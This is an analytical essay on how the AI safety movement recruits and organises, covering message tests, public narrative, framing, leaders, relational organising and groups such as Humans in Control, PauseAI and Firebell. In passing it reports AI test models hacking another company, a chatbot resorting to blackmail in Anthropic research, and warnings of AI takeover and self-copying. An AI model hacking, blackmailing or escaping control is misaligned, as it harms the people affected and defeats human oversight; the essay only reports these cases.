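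The post also says, citing the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, co-written by Seismic staff, reports that this concern held steady at around 60 per cent. The reported fall is therefore not good enough evidence that extinction warnings are backfiring.

People who prefer to lead with extinction can argue that averages are the wrong measure, because a movement needs a small number of very committed people as well as many mild supporters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community itself. If such a warning turned one adult in 500 into a dedicated volunteer, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them, too few for a message test to detect, but a country with 250 million adults would gain half a million volunteers. Extinction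 messages may also suit particular audiences. ControlAI used them to win public backing for AI safety measures from more than 100 British parliamentarians, according to the very post that argues against such messages.

Both rankings that put extinction last came before the Hugging Face incident. If Engagious is right that a real case made catastrophe believable, messages about extinction might rank higher now, although the autumn polls showed no general jump in concern.

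The evidence is strong enough to show that a campaign seeking signatures from the general public should open with an issue closer to people's daily lives than extinction, and that it can raise extinction later without making people care less about the other issues. The tests don't show whether those who sign would stay involved in a campaign about loss of control. The post says its least proven claim is that rules won by campaigning on nearer harms would also help govern the most advanced AI.

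Climate campaigners have shown how to test messages outside a survey. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The adverts for local events either urged people to come or politely invited them, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). An AI group could randomly assign some towns to see adverts about extinction and others to see adverts about jobs or children, then compare how many people in each group of towns were still members a year later.

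## How much does a movement depend on leaders and stories?

A movement can start without a famous leader, but it needs people who can explain why its cause matters and what to do next. Fame helps most when there are already groups for newly interested people to join.

In June 2025 Social Change Lab, the British research group that later tested messages about AI harms, named five conditions that decide whether a movement takes off. Its article, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, complained that AI safety had "yet to find its lead vocalist". By December 2026 the five conditions stood roughly as follows:

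- **Grievances:** Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but very few rank it among the country's main problems.
- **Trigger events:** OpenAI's test models hacked another company in July, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm in September, but neither event clearly raised public concern.
- **Leaders and narratives:** Several well-known people now campaign on AI, and they tell different stories about what is wrong.
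- **Resources:** Donors pay for rallies and online videos, but one industry-friendly political network alone launched with more than $100 million.
- **Political opportunities:** Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, while CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) notes that President Trump wanted to accelerate.

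Social Change Lab probably underestimated public grievances about AI, even as they stood in 2025. It thought people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, but that same month Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Its complaint about leaders and narratives is harder to judge.

### What a story does that a fact doesn't

Marshall Ganz, who teaches organising at Harvard, distinguishes two ways of understanding the world in *Public Narrative, Collective Action, and Power* (2011), an idea he takes from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Analysis helps people work out how to act, and narrative helps them feel why they should. In a story, a character meets a challenge, makes a choice and lives with the outcome. Listeners who identify with the character feel what is at stake.

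If Ruth, the invented billing clerk, reads that fraudsters can clone a voice from a short recording, she learns a fact. But if another mother describes hearing her daughter sob down the phone and having a minute to decide whether to pay, Ruth starts thinking about what she would have done.

Ganz also explains why frightening people often fails to make them act. Anxiety makes people pay attention, but they tend to withdraw, freeze or lash out unless they also have hope, which leads them to look for a solution. He therefore matches each obstacle to action with a feeling that can overcome it: inertia with urgency, apathy with anger, fear with hope, isolation with solidarity, and self-doubt with the belief that one person can make a difference.

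Ganz teaches this method and illustrates it with examples, but his chapter doesn't test it. His main example is Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which ended by asking people to elect John Kerry. Kerry lost, but neither a loss nor a win would show whether the speech worked.

Stories can also mislead people about causes. Social Change Lab writes that a facial recognition system misidentified Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, and that his wrongful arrest became a rallying point that forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco banned its city agencies from using it in May 2019, eight months before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

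### Self, us and now

Ganz's method, public narrative, has three parts. In a story of self, speakers describe a moment when they had to choose, so that listeners can see what they value. A story of us recalls something the listeners have been through together. A story of now presents an urgent challenge and asks for a particular choice. Here is how Ruth might use it with twenty parents in a school library:

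- **Self:** "In March somebody rang me in my son's voice and asked for bail money. I hung up and called his school, and he was in maths. I was too embarrassed to tell anyone for a week. When I did, two people at work had had the same call."
- **Us:** "We're the parents who got the crossing guard back when the county cut the job. None of us knew anything about road safety."
- **Now:** "On Thursday a state senate committee votes on a bill about voice cloning. Our senator hasn't decided. Her number is on the card, and I'd like us all to leave a message before we go home."

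Campaigns about loss of control struggle with the last part, the choice they ask people to make. Ganz warns that asking everyone to be better people is too vague, and that listing 53 possible actions makes each one trivial. His example of a good choice is whether to boycott the buses until the company desegregates them. A speaker who wants a treaty on superintelligence needs a step towards it that twenty parents could take that evening.

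Jacob Coxon told a story of self in September 2026. The 27-year-old, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic because, he said, neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

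Coxon's story is powerful because he gave something up. But very few of his readers had a job at an AI lab to resign from, so they could admire his choice without being able to copy it.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

A story usually carries a frame, which is an account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the sociological research on frames, Benford and Snow (2000) describe three tasks that activists use them for: to diagnose the problem and assign blame, to propose a remedy and a plan for achieving it (called prognostic framing), and to motivate people to join in. According to Polletta and Chen (2011), clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win supporters.

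People who agree on a problem can still disagree bitterly about what is to blame. Benford studied the American campaign for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s, where peace groups variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated world order, the United States and the Soviet Union. What activists blame tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable. Those who blame runaway technology will probably want to stop it, for example, but taking away the defence industry's contracts may be enough for activists who blame the industry.

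AI campaigners have the same disagreement. Lin and Ganz, in *AI and Practicing Democracy*, object even to the phrase "responsible AI", because it implies that the machine makes the choices. They want people to ask who builds AI, who profits from it and how citizens could gain enough power to direct it. Campaigners worried about loss of control could reply that a system nobody can correct is dangerous no matter who owns it.

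Benford found that disarmament activists gave one another four kinds of reason to act: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was a duty. The more they stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they believed they could do anything about it. They kept going by appealing to duty. This evidence comes from a single movement, but it is highly relevant to AI, because the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an extremely severe threat and does little to suggest that action would work.

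Opponents also produce frames. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of the technology. Benford and Snow note that such attacks put activists on the defensive but often force them to explain their remedy better. Chinese students in 1989 expected the state to call them counter-revolutionaries, so they asked for reform and chose tactics that fitted traditional ideas of self-sacrifice.

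### Three stories about AI

McQue (2026) points out in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the debate has many competing voices and doesn't divide neatly into two sides. Three stories account for much of the public's recruitment.

| Story | Villain | Victim | Remedy | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by uncontrolled machines | AI that nobody can stop, and the companies racing to build it | Everyone, including the builders | A ban or an international halt | Researchers, officials and people who already follow AI |
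| Billionaires taking power | The owners of AI companies | Workers and voters | Government action to curb the companies | Populists on the left and right |
| Defence of human work and family | Firms that replace workers or endanger children | Workers, parents and children | Union agreements and child safety laws | Unions, congregations and parents |

Geoffrey Hinton tells the extinction story, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their book. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are the best-known people telling the story about billionaires. Many lesser-known people tell the third story, including Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who told Axios that politicians should make safety as important as innovation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists both women among the speakers at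 the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Sanders, Bannon, Coxon, a Catholic archbishop and two Hollywood actors were also on the programme.

The Assembly showed that people can agree on a villain and still want different remedies. Bannon told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Sanders attacked the same men. But *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) adds that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred an order from Trump. Sanders was also about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, so he had in effect combined the villain of the second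 story with the remedy of the first.

Some sympathisers think the extinction story fails because it lacks a villain. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, told a reporter for Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* that without a moral argument, such as the left's case against billionaires or the right's defence of the family, campaigners would reach only people who already agreed. Protesters in San Francisco that July carried a poster reading "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", which presents the obvious villains as victims. Coxon's charge that the labs were gambling with people's lives suggests campaigners can give the extinction story a villain.

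There are reasons not to want a villain in the story. Officials who have to negotiate with AI companies can more easily accept that a technology is dangerous than that its makers are wicked. Blaming billionaires may also put off some Republicans, although Bannon's version of the story is evidence that it needn't. And a campaign that recruits people to oppose billionaires could lose those supporters if a government takes over the same dangerous research.

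Critics of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* mostly attack its diagnosis. The film centres on a story of self, in which co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts what kind of world his child will live in. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* calls for more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who blames Silicon Valley's politics, and says the film doesn't look hard enough at what drives AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses the film of making the loudest doomers look reasonable, and says Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to bomb AI labs. That is a hostile summary of their book, which calls for an international ban, with military force as a last resort against a country that defies it.

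### Training people to tell the story

*The AI Doc* took $1.3 million at the box office, or roughly 100,000 tickets at American prices, while its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube. This gap helps explain why AI safety groups have turned to people who already have an audience online. When The Philadelphia Inquirer's article appeared in April, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator had 1.6 million.

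The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco, trains such creators. It chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for its first eight-week course, which ended in March 2026, and required them to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its co-founder reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. *Meet the Fellows* introduces a second group of 14. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects through its own digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

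Plz Don't Kill Us, a looser scheme partly funded by MIRI, housed nearly 60 creators in Berkeley for July 2026. They had to post one video a day, on any subject, or leave. The organisers hoped that creators who kept their own style would earn an audience's trust and might one day use it to talk about AI. One fellow, who had more than 1.3 million followers for fashion and make-up, posted about OpenAI's hacking incident. But the scheme's most viewed video was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend, and one of its most successful videos on AI, with more than 6 million views, corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use.

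Views are a poor measure of a movement. One of the organisers told Transformer that he hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would have, but some Frame fellows also started online communities that gained more than 100 sign-ups in their first week. Chasing views also tempts people to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, posted a video whose title described a chatbot resorting to blackmail, and it flopped. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

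Opponents call all this astroturfing, which means presenting a professionally organised campaign as spontaneous. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had just run a course for content creators, described the Berkeley scheme as "fueled by unaccountable dark money". One of the scheme's fellows conceded that the technical definition fitted. The charge is fair if creators hide who pays them, but much weaker if they disclose it and remain free to disagree. Hank Green, a science presenter, made a sponsored episode with ControlAI and still told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

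### Did King make the movement?

Social Change Lab cites Martin Luther King Jr and Greta Thunberg as examples of leaders. Both belonged to movements that became famous, so these examples can't show how many movements failed despite having a gifted leader. They are more useful for comparing a leader who causes a movement with one whom a movement makes visible.

King's part in the Montgomery bus boycott is mostly the second kind. Jo Ann Robinson of the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professional women, warned the mayor about a boycott in May 1954, before King became a pastor in the city. When police arrested Rosa Parks on 1 December 1955, Robinson and a few helpers copied tens of thousands of leaflets overnight. E. D. Nixon, a local union leader, phoned the ministers. The boycott had already begun when its organisers chose King, then 26, as their president on 5 December.

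The sociologist Aldon Morris argued in 1984 that churches, colleges and local branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) gave the civil rights movement its money, meeting places and members. In 1987 the historian Clayborne Carson argued that the Black freedom struggle would have taken a similar course even if King had never lived. Nobody can test this claim, and it is more convincing for Montgomery than for later years, when King's fame raised money and put pressure on presidents. King was also exceptionally good at interpreting events. Ganz points out that the "I Have a Dream" speech began with a nightmare, America's unpaid debt to its Black citizens, which King used to explain why the country had to act now.

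Ella Baker directed the NAACP's branches in the 1940s and later ran the office of Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. She thought that the movement had made King, and that relying on a great man taught everyone else to wait for him. In April 1960 she brought together students who had been holding sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, and encouraged them to form an independent group instead of a youth wing of King's organisation. They formed the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, whose organisers spent years developing local leaders in the rural South.

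Thunberg comes closer to having caused a movement. In August 2018, aged 15, she sat alone outside the Swedish parliament. The following March, more than a million pupils around the world went on strike from school. Climate groups had existed for decades, as Social Change Lab acknowledges, and they helped the strikes grow, but weekly school strikes on that scale were new. Thunberg's example also spread because it was easy to copy, since pupils needed only a placard and some willingness to get into trouble for missing school on a Friday.

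Research on Thunberg can't establish how much influence she had. Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues surveyed 1,303 American adults for a 2021 study and found that those who knew more about Thunberg were more willing to join in climate action. Knowing about her may have encouraged them, or people who were already willing to act may have followed the news about her.

In one respect, Coxon looks more like King than Thunberg, because groups were already working on his cause when he resigned. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) credits his resignation with reigniting the debate about extinction. But Irreplaceable had launched the month before, PauseAI was three years old, and the Future of Life Institute had a stage for him a week after he resigned. Without those groups, his readers would have had far fewer ways to get involved. Ganz likewise thinks movement leadership involves far more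 than a charismatic public figure. He describes charisma as the capacity to give other people hope, and thinks many people have it but need encouragement to use it.

### Relying on one person

A movement that depends on one person is vulnerable to losing them. King's organisation never recovered its influence after his assassination in 1968. Opponents can also concentrate their attacks on that person, as the FBI did when it bugged King's hotel rooms and tried to disgrace him. In AI, Gebru faced retaliation from her employer, according to Social Change Lab. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A blog in the name of the alleged attacker had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If the public closely identifies AI safety with those two authors, a crime like that can more easily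 damage everyone else who works on it.

Leaders also bring their other opinions, careers and quarrels to a movement. When Thunberg posted in support of Gaza in October 2023, the German branch of her movement publicly distanced itself, which it could do because it had its own leaders. Bannon may win over listeners who would never trust Sanders, but each would drive away many of the other's supporters if he became the cause's most prominent advocate. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, lost a congressional primary that had centred on AI safety, and opponents can present one candidate's defeat as the public's verdict on the issue.

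Refusing to have any leaders doesn't solve the problem, because journalists will choose someone to quote. Ganz similarly argues that individuals who don't tell their own story leave others to tell it for them. It is safer to have many speakers, each with a different audience. One way to produce them is the snowflake model, in which leaders train small teams whose members then lead their own. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and lived for years in London, makes videos about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70 per cent women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora. She told the Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

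## How do relational organising and distributed leadership work?

Relational organising means recruiting people through their friends, relatives and colleagues. Distributed leadership means giving those recruits enough responsibility to recruit and lead others. Experiments on voting suggest that a request from a friend works much better than most campaign contact. It's less clear that relational organising can build a lasting movement on AI, partly because no AI group seems to publish figures on how many of its volunteers stay.

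### From a conversation to a new team

The first step is a one-to-one conversation in which the organiser mostly listens. Suppose Ruth, the invented billing clerk, has coffee with Denise, a mother from her son's school. Ruth asks what Denise thinks about AI and learns that her daughter spends two hours a night talking to a chatbot. Ruth might never have heard this if she had opened with superintelligence. PauseAI tells its local organisers that the best volunteers are often people they already know. It also advises them to meet each new volunteer one-to-one, find out why they joined and suggest a job that suits them.

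Many people who worry about AI keep the worry to themselves. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urges readers of *Feel powerless about AI risk?* to tell friends and family how their own thinking has changed, and to look out for acquaintances who are starting to get concerned. The advice is sensible, but Wiblin doesn't test it. These conversations can also leave listeners more frightened and no better able to act.

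An organiser therefore ends by asking for a small commitment. PauseAI's example is an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. Ruth might ask Denise to come on Thursday and bring one other parent. If Denise says yes and turns up, Ruth learns that Denise is willing to act, which an opinion poll could not have told her.

In a house meeting, a host invites perhaps ten acquaintances home to hear a story, talk about it and decide what to do. The organiser Fred Ross used house meetings to build Mexican American civic groups in California in the 1950s, and taught the technique to Cesar Chavez. Marshall Ganz, who developed public narrative, learned the technique while working for Chavez's farm workers' union. A presentation in a library can reach more people, but they have less reason to come back, because they don't know the host or each other.

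Discussion by itself may not change much. After PauseAI's London march in February 2026, people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries about AI. PauseAI wrote that those who had come because of present harms converged on its demand for a pause. An attendee disputed this in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's appeal for funds, writing that people at the tables had only listed concerns and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began.

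The next step is to form a team in which each person has a job. PauseAI suggests roles such as writing to local papers, speaking at other groups' meetings, arranging visits to congressional offices and planning events. It recommends meetings of about an hour, where everyone says what they will do before the next one. Team members can easily end up just listening to their leader. Lin and Ganz have used AI to analyse conversations in team meetings, and give the example of a "coordinator" who does 80 per cent of the talking.

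Finally, a volunteer leaves to lead a new team. After a few months Denise starts one with four parents from her daughter's swimming club, and Ruth rings her every fortnight to help. Lin and Ganz call this a cascade, in which learners become leaders who teach others to lead. This step is hard for Ruth because she has to give up her most reliable volunteer.

### The snowflake model

The snowflake model repeats that last step until the group has several layers. One organiser supports five leaders, each of them supports five more, and each of those 25 supports five volunteers, making 125 volunteers in the outer layer. Calling each volunteer for half an hour a month would take one organiser more than 62 hours. In the snowflake, nobody supports more than five people, which takes two and a half hours a month.

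The weak points are the leaders near the centre. If one of the first five drops out, five team leaders and 25 volunteers lose their link to the organisation. Groups can reduce this risk by having two people share each role, and PauseAI tells anyone starting a local group to find a partner early. A message can also change as it passes through several layers, so the volunteers furthest from the organiser may campaign for something the organiser didn't want.

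Hahrie Han compared local chapters and found that those with the most engaged members both mobilised and organised, which helps explain why a group needs more than distributed leadership. Mobilising brought in new people through quick tasks that each could do alone. Organising turned some of them into leaders by giving them work they had to do together, letting them make decisions and coaching them through it. Those leaders then ran the next round of mobilising. A group needs people like them to follow up with newcomers, for example by phoning the hundreds who may sign up at a rally.

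Comparing chapters can't prove that organising caused the higher engagement, because unusually committed members may make organising easier. Han's later field experiments, published in 2016, are better evidence of cause. Members of a civic association were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association approached them in a way that built a relationship. Because these people were already members, the experiments don't show how to recruit strangers.

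### How fast can a group grow?

Suppose each active member of a group holds ten conversations in a round, which might last two months. One listener in ten joins, and half of those who join stay active. Each member then adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 new active members per round. If no active members left, a group of 20 would grow to 30 after one round, 45 after two, and more than 1,100 after ten.

In practice some existing members leave because they move house, have babies, quarrel or lose interest. Each round, the group therefore multiplies by the share of existing members who stay plus 0.5, the number of new members that each existing member brings in.

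| Existing members who stay each round | Group multiplies by | Size after ten rounds, starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 1,153 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 276 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 7 |

In the third row, the 20 members hold 200 conversations and recruit 20 people every round. Ten of the recruits stay and ten existing members leave, so the group doesn't grow, though from outside it would look busy and successful.

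Retention often matters more than recruitment. If the group in the third row increases its conversations from 10 to 14 per member, it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and reaches 124 people after ten rounds. If it instead makes better follow-up calls, so that 70 per cent of both newcomers and existing members stay, it grows by a factor of 1.4 each round and reaches 579. Better retention has a larger effect here because it applies to existing members as well as newcomers.

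These sums are too optimistic because they assume that members never run out of friends to talk to. A member with 40 acquaintances who might listen will have spoken to all of them after four rounds, and Ruth and Denise know many of the same parents. If only one listener in 20 joined, a group that kept 80 per cent of its members would have 33 people after ten rounds instead of 276. Recruits from a different workplace or congregation are therefore especially valuable, because they bring new acquaintances.

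### What experiments show about friends and strangers

The best evidence on requests from friends comes from elections, where researchers can check public records to see who voted. In 2019 the political scientists Donald Green and Oliver McClellan tested a scheme called Turnout Nation. Volunteer captains listed people they knew, and the researchers randomly chose which of those people each captain would urge to vote. Turnout rose by about 13 percentage points among the chosen friends and relatives, whereas a visit from a canvasser usually adds only a few points.

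That was a small pilot, so the true effect could be much lower. Captains who will keep pressing their relatives until they vote are also probably rare. Aaron Schein and colleagues studied Outvote, an app whose users texted their contacts before the 2018 midterms, and estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by about 8 percentage points. The app had randomised part of its system, but users still chose whom to text, which made the effect hard to isolate and left a wide margin of error.

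Friends seem to need to do the asking themselves. On the day of the 2010 midterms, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had already clicked "I voted". The reminder raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points compared with no reminder. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, since many users may not have noticed the reminder, but a friend's picture clearly doesn't work as well as a phone call.

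In deep canvassing, canvassers try to change strangers' minds by asking about their experiences, listening without judging and offering a personal story in return. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose a fabricated study of the technique, tested it in Miami. Canvassers talked to some voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and to a control group about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the effect lasted at least three months.

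Their larger 2020 study covered three experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, canvassers reduced hostility towards unauthorised immigrants for at least four months when they exchanged stories with voters as well as making arguments. The same arguments alone had no detectable effect.

| Contact | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative urges someone to vote (Turnout Nation) | Voting | About 13 points |
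| Friend sends a text (Outvote) | Voting | About 8 points |
| Facebook reminder with friends' pictures | Voting | 0.4 points |
| Stranger exchanges stories and gives arguments | Hostility to unauthorised immigrants | Fell by 0.08 standard deviations |
| Stranger gives arguments only | The same | None detected |

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small, but most campaign messages fade much sooner than four months.

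### What carries over to AI

The voting experiments are encouraging because AI campaigners face a similar problem to get-out-the-vote campaigners. Most people agree that voting is worthwhile, and most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but the difficulty in both cases is getting them to act on those views.

But voting is a single, familiar act on a known date, whereas joining Ruth's group means turning up repeatedly with no obvious end. A scheme that raises turnout by 13 points might raise membership by much less, and these experiments didn't measure whether anybody was still involved a year later.

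Evidence from riskier campaigns suggests that friendships matter for bigger commitments. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied the applications of 959 people accepted for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. About a quarter withdrew. Those who went weren't much more convinced of the cause than those who withdrew, but they had more ties to other participants. McAdam couldn't assign friends at random, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of person who makes activist friends.

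Deep canvassing is harder to transfer to AI risk because it relies on both people having some experience of the subject, such as being judged for who they are. Ruth can tell a story about a cloned voice, and Denise can reply with one about her daughter's chatbot. Neither has lived through a loss of control over AI, which is another reason to start with dangers people know from their own lives.

AI is also technical, and friends ask questions that are hard to answer. Somebody at Ruth's meeting will want to know whether a model can really copy itself to another computer, and if she bluffs, she may lose a friend's trust as well as a recruit. She needs to be able to say that she'll find out, which doesn't require expertise in machine learning and gives her a reason to ring back.

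Appeals that don't come from friends also work. In the British petition experiments, seven minutes with a chatbot raised signing by more than 12 percentage points. If a chatbot can get signatures that easily, the case for relational organising depends on what happens after people sign. Recruiting through friends also tends to bring in members like the existing ones, which is a serious problem for a field that began among researchers and effective altruists.

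### Humans in Control

The American group Humans in Control is the clearest attempt to apply the snowflake model to AI. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 because grassroots advocacy seemed to be missing from efforts to make AI safe. Jon Warnow took over as executive director on 10 August. He co-founded the climate group 350.org, helped organise the People's Climate March and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. Humans in Control says it now needs someone with deeper experience of running a grassroots organisation for several years.

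The organisation's paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then build their own teams. It has three principles: AI should help people instead of replacing them, companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and nobody should build AI that people can't control. Volunteers talk about jobs, scams, data centres and children as well as catastrophe. The long-term goal is an international agreement that bars any company or country from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

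Humans in Control is concentrating on states that are likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Candidates there hold many small events and are still working out their positions, so a few dozen volunteers who keep asking about AI can get a lot of attention. Early primaries can also be close. Bernie Sanders won New Hampshire in 2020 by fewer than 4,000 votes. The plan can therefore work even while AI is a low priority for most voters. The group hopes that whoever wins the presidency will take executive action early in 2029.

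Unusually for a campaign, Humans in Control published a list of ways it might fail. The first is that in-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in 2028, which seems a real danger. About 14 months remain before the early contests, enough for seven two-month rounds. A group that grew by 30% in each round would go from 100 volunteers to about 630. That could be enough to question candidates in a small state, but not to build a national movement. Humans in Control is adding remote programmes to its local chapters in the hope of growing faster.

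Humans in Control also fears that people will care about present harms but not want to organise over loss of control, so it teaches volunteers how the two are connected. That may work, but there is little evidence yet that people who join over one danger stay to campaign about another. The group also fears that volunteers might push for policies that do nothing about the risks that worry it most. It relies on training, community agreements and clear core messages to prevent this, and those will be harder to maintain as new leaders train others.

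The group may also fail to win trust across party lines. It says its language about accountability and protecting families has appealed to both sides, but admits that its team needs to be more politically diverse. Its choice of partners may not help. Irreplaceable lists Humans in Control as a partner in its October walkout, alongside the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which many Republicans would see as opponents.

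The fifth risk, which looks like the most serious, is that politics or technology develops differently from what the group expects. Paul Christiano has warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Gates now thinks the window for slowing AI down is probably short. If either is right, executive action in early 2029 could come too late. Humans in Control replies that trained leaders and local relationships can be redirected to a new target, and that it also supports efforts to win safeguards from the current administration.

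Grassroots pressure can't produce an international agreement by itself. Somebody also has to write the policy, work out how to verify compliance and negotiate with other governments.

Humans in Control's first big public test was "AI Reality Check" on 14 November 2026, when volunteers across the country were to give a presentation on AI risks in their own towns. Three weeks later, the group doesn't seem to have published how many events took place, how many people came or how many signed up. When it announced the event, it said that volunteers were forming teams and giving presentations in several states, but that it was too early to tell whether they would stay, take on real responsibility and keep teams going without close help from staff. Those are the right questions to ask, and attendance on the day wouldn't have answered them.

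### PauseAI's chapters and the Firebell proposal

PauseAI has been organising for three years longer and is more decentralised. A global team looks after the common message and international campaigns, national groups set strategy for their own countries, and local groups run most events. In 2025 PauseAI offered each new volunteer a one-to-one call, then asked them to act with a local group, start one or join a project team. In Germany, an experienced volunteer travels to a new city, helps with leaflets and the first event, and then keeps in touch through a monthly call.

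PauseAI's chapters can adapt their work to local conditions but can't contradict its basic documents, and the global team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. These rules protect against drift better than training alone, but they also let a few people at the centre decide what counts as drift.

By its own account, PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries. Its French branch has more than 100 paying members. PauseAI says it receives about 200 volunteer applications a month, or 2,400 a year. It would gain 1,200 active volunteers a year if half of those applicants became active, but only 120 if one in 20 did. PauseAI hasn't published what share of applicants become active, although it says newcomers are arriving faster than it can take them in. It had no participation numbers until it introduced an emailing tool in 2026.

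One commenter on PauseAI's funding appeal pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than PauseAI, and suspected that many people want a slowdown but don't want to be associated with the group. PauseAI replied that signatures are the shallow, visible part of a movement, whereas it was developing people who take charge of the issue and persuade their own friends. This is a good distinction, but outsiders can't check whether PauseAI is succeeding without knowing how many of those people stay involved.

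Another commenter liked the strategy but hadn't donated because the global organisation doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. The American groups belong to PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders. It has advertised for volunteers to run local groups for five to ten hours a week. A staff member says PauseAI US's top priority is now getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

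In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026) proposes Firebell, a much lighter kind of group that people would join by endorsing a short statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by talking to their families at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians, wearing bell earrings or ringing real bells across a city at eight every evening. Their main task would be to recruit more members, perhaps with leaderboards showing who had recruited the most. In late November, Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

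Firebell could spread much faster than a snowflake, because a new member can start recruiting the same day. Hearing bells from several neighbours might also convince people that others share their worry. But the proposal involves much more mobilising than organising. Members would have a forum and guides, but the basic plan doesn't assign anyone to phone a member who has gone quiet. Britain's weekly applause for health workers in 2020, also held at eight in the evening, spread across the country but ended after ten weeks.

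| | Humans in Control | PauseAI | Firebell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step for a recruit | Help with a presentation or join a team | One-to-one call, then a local group or project | Endorse a statement |
| Who develops new leaders | Staff, then volunteer leaders | National and local groups | Nobody specified |
| Protection against drift | Training and community agreements | Shared documents and control of the name | One fixed statement |
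| Published growth figures | None found | Applications, countries and French members | Not yet launched |
| Published retention figures | None found | None found | Not yet launched |

### Paying for it

Relational organising relies on a lot of unpaid time, but it also needs money. Somebody has to train the leaders, and volunteers who spend ten hours a week running a group shouldn't also have to pay for the room. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In the summer of 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. It was still holding rallies in Berlin and London in November.

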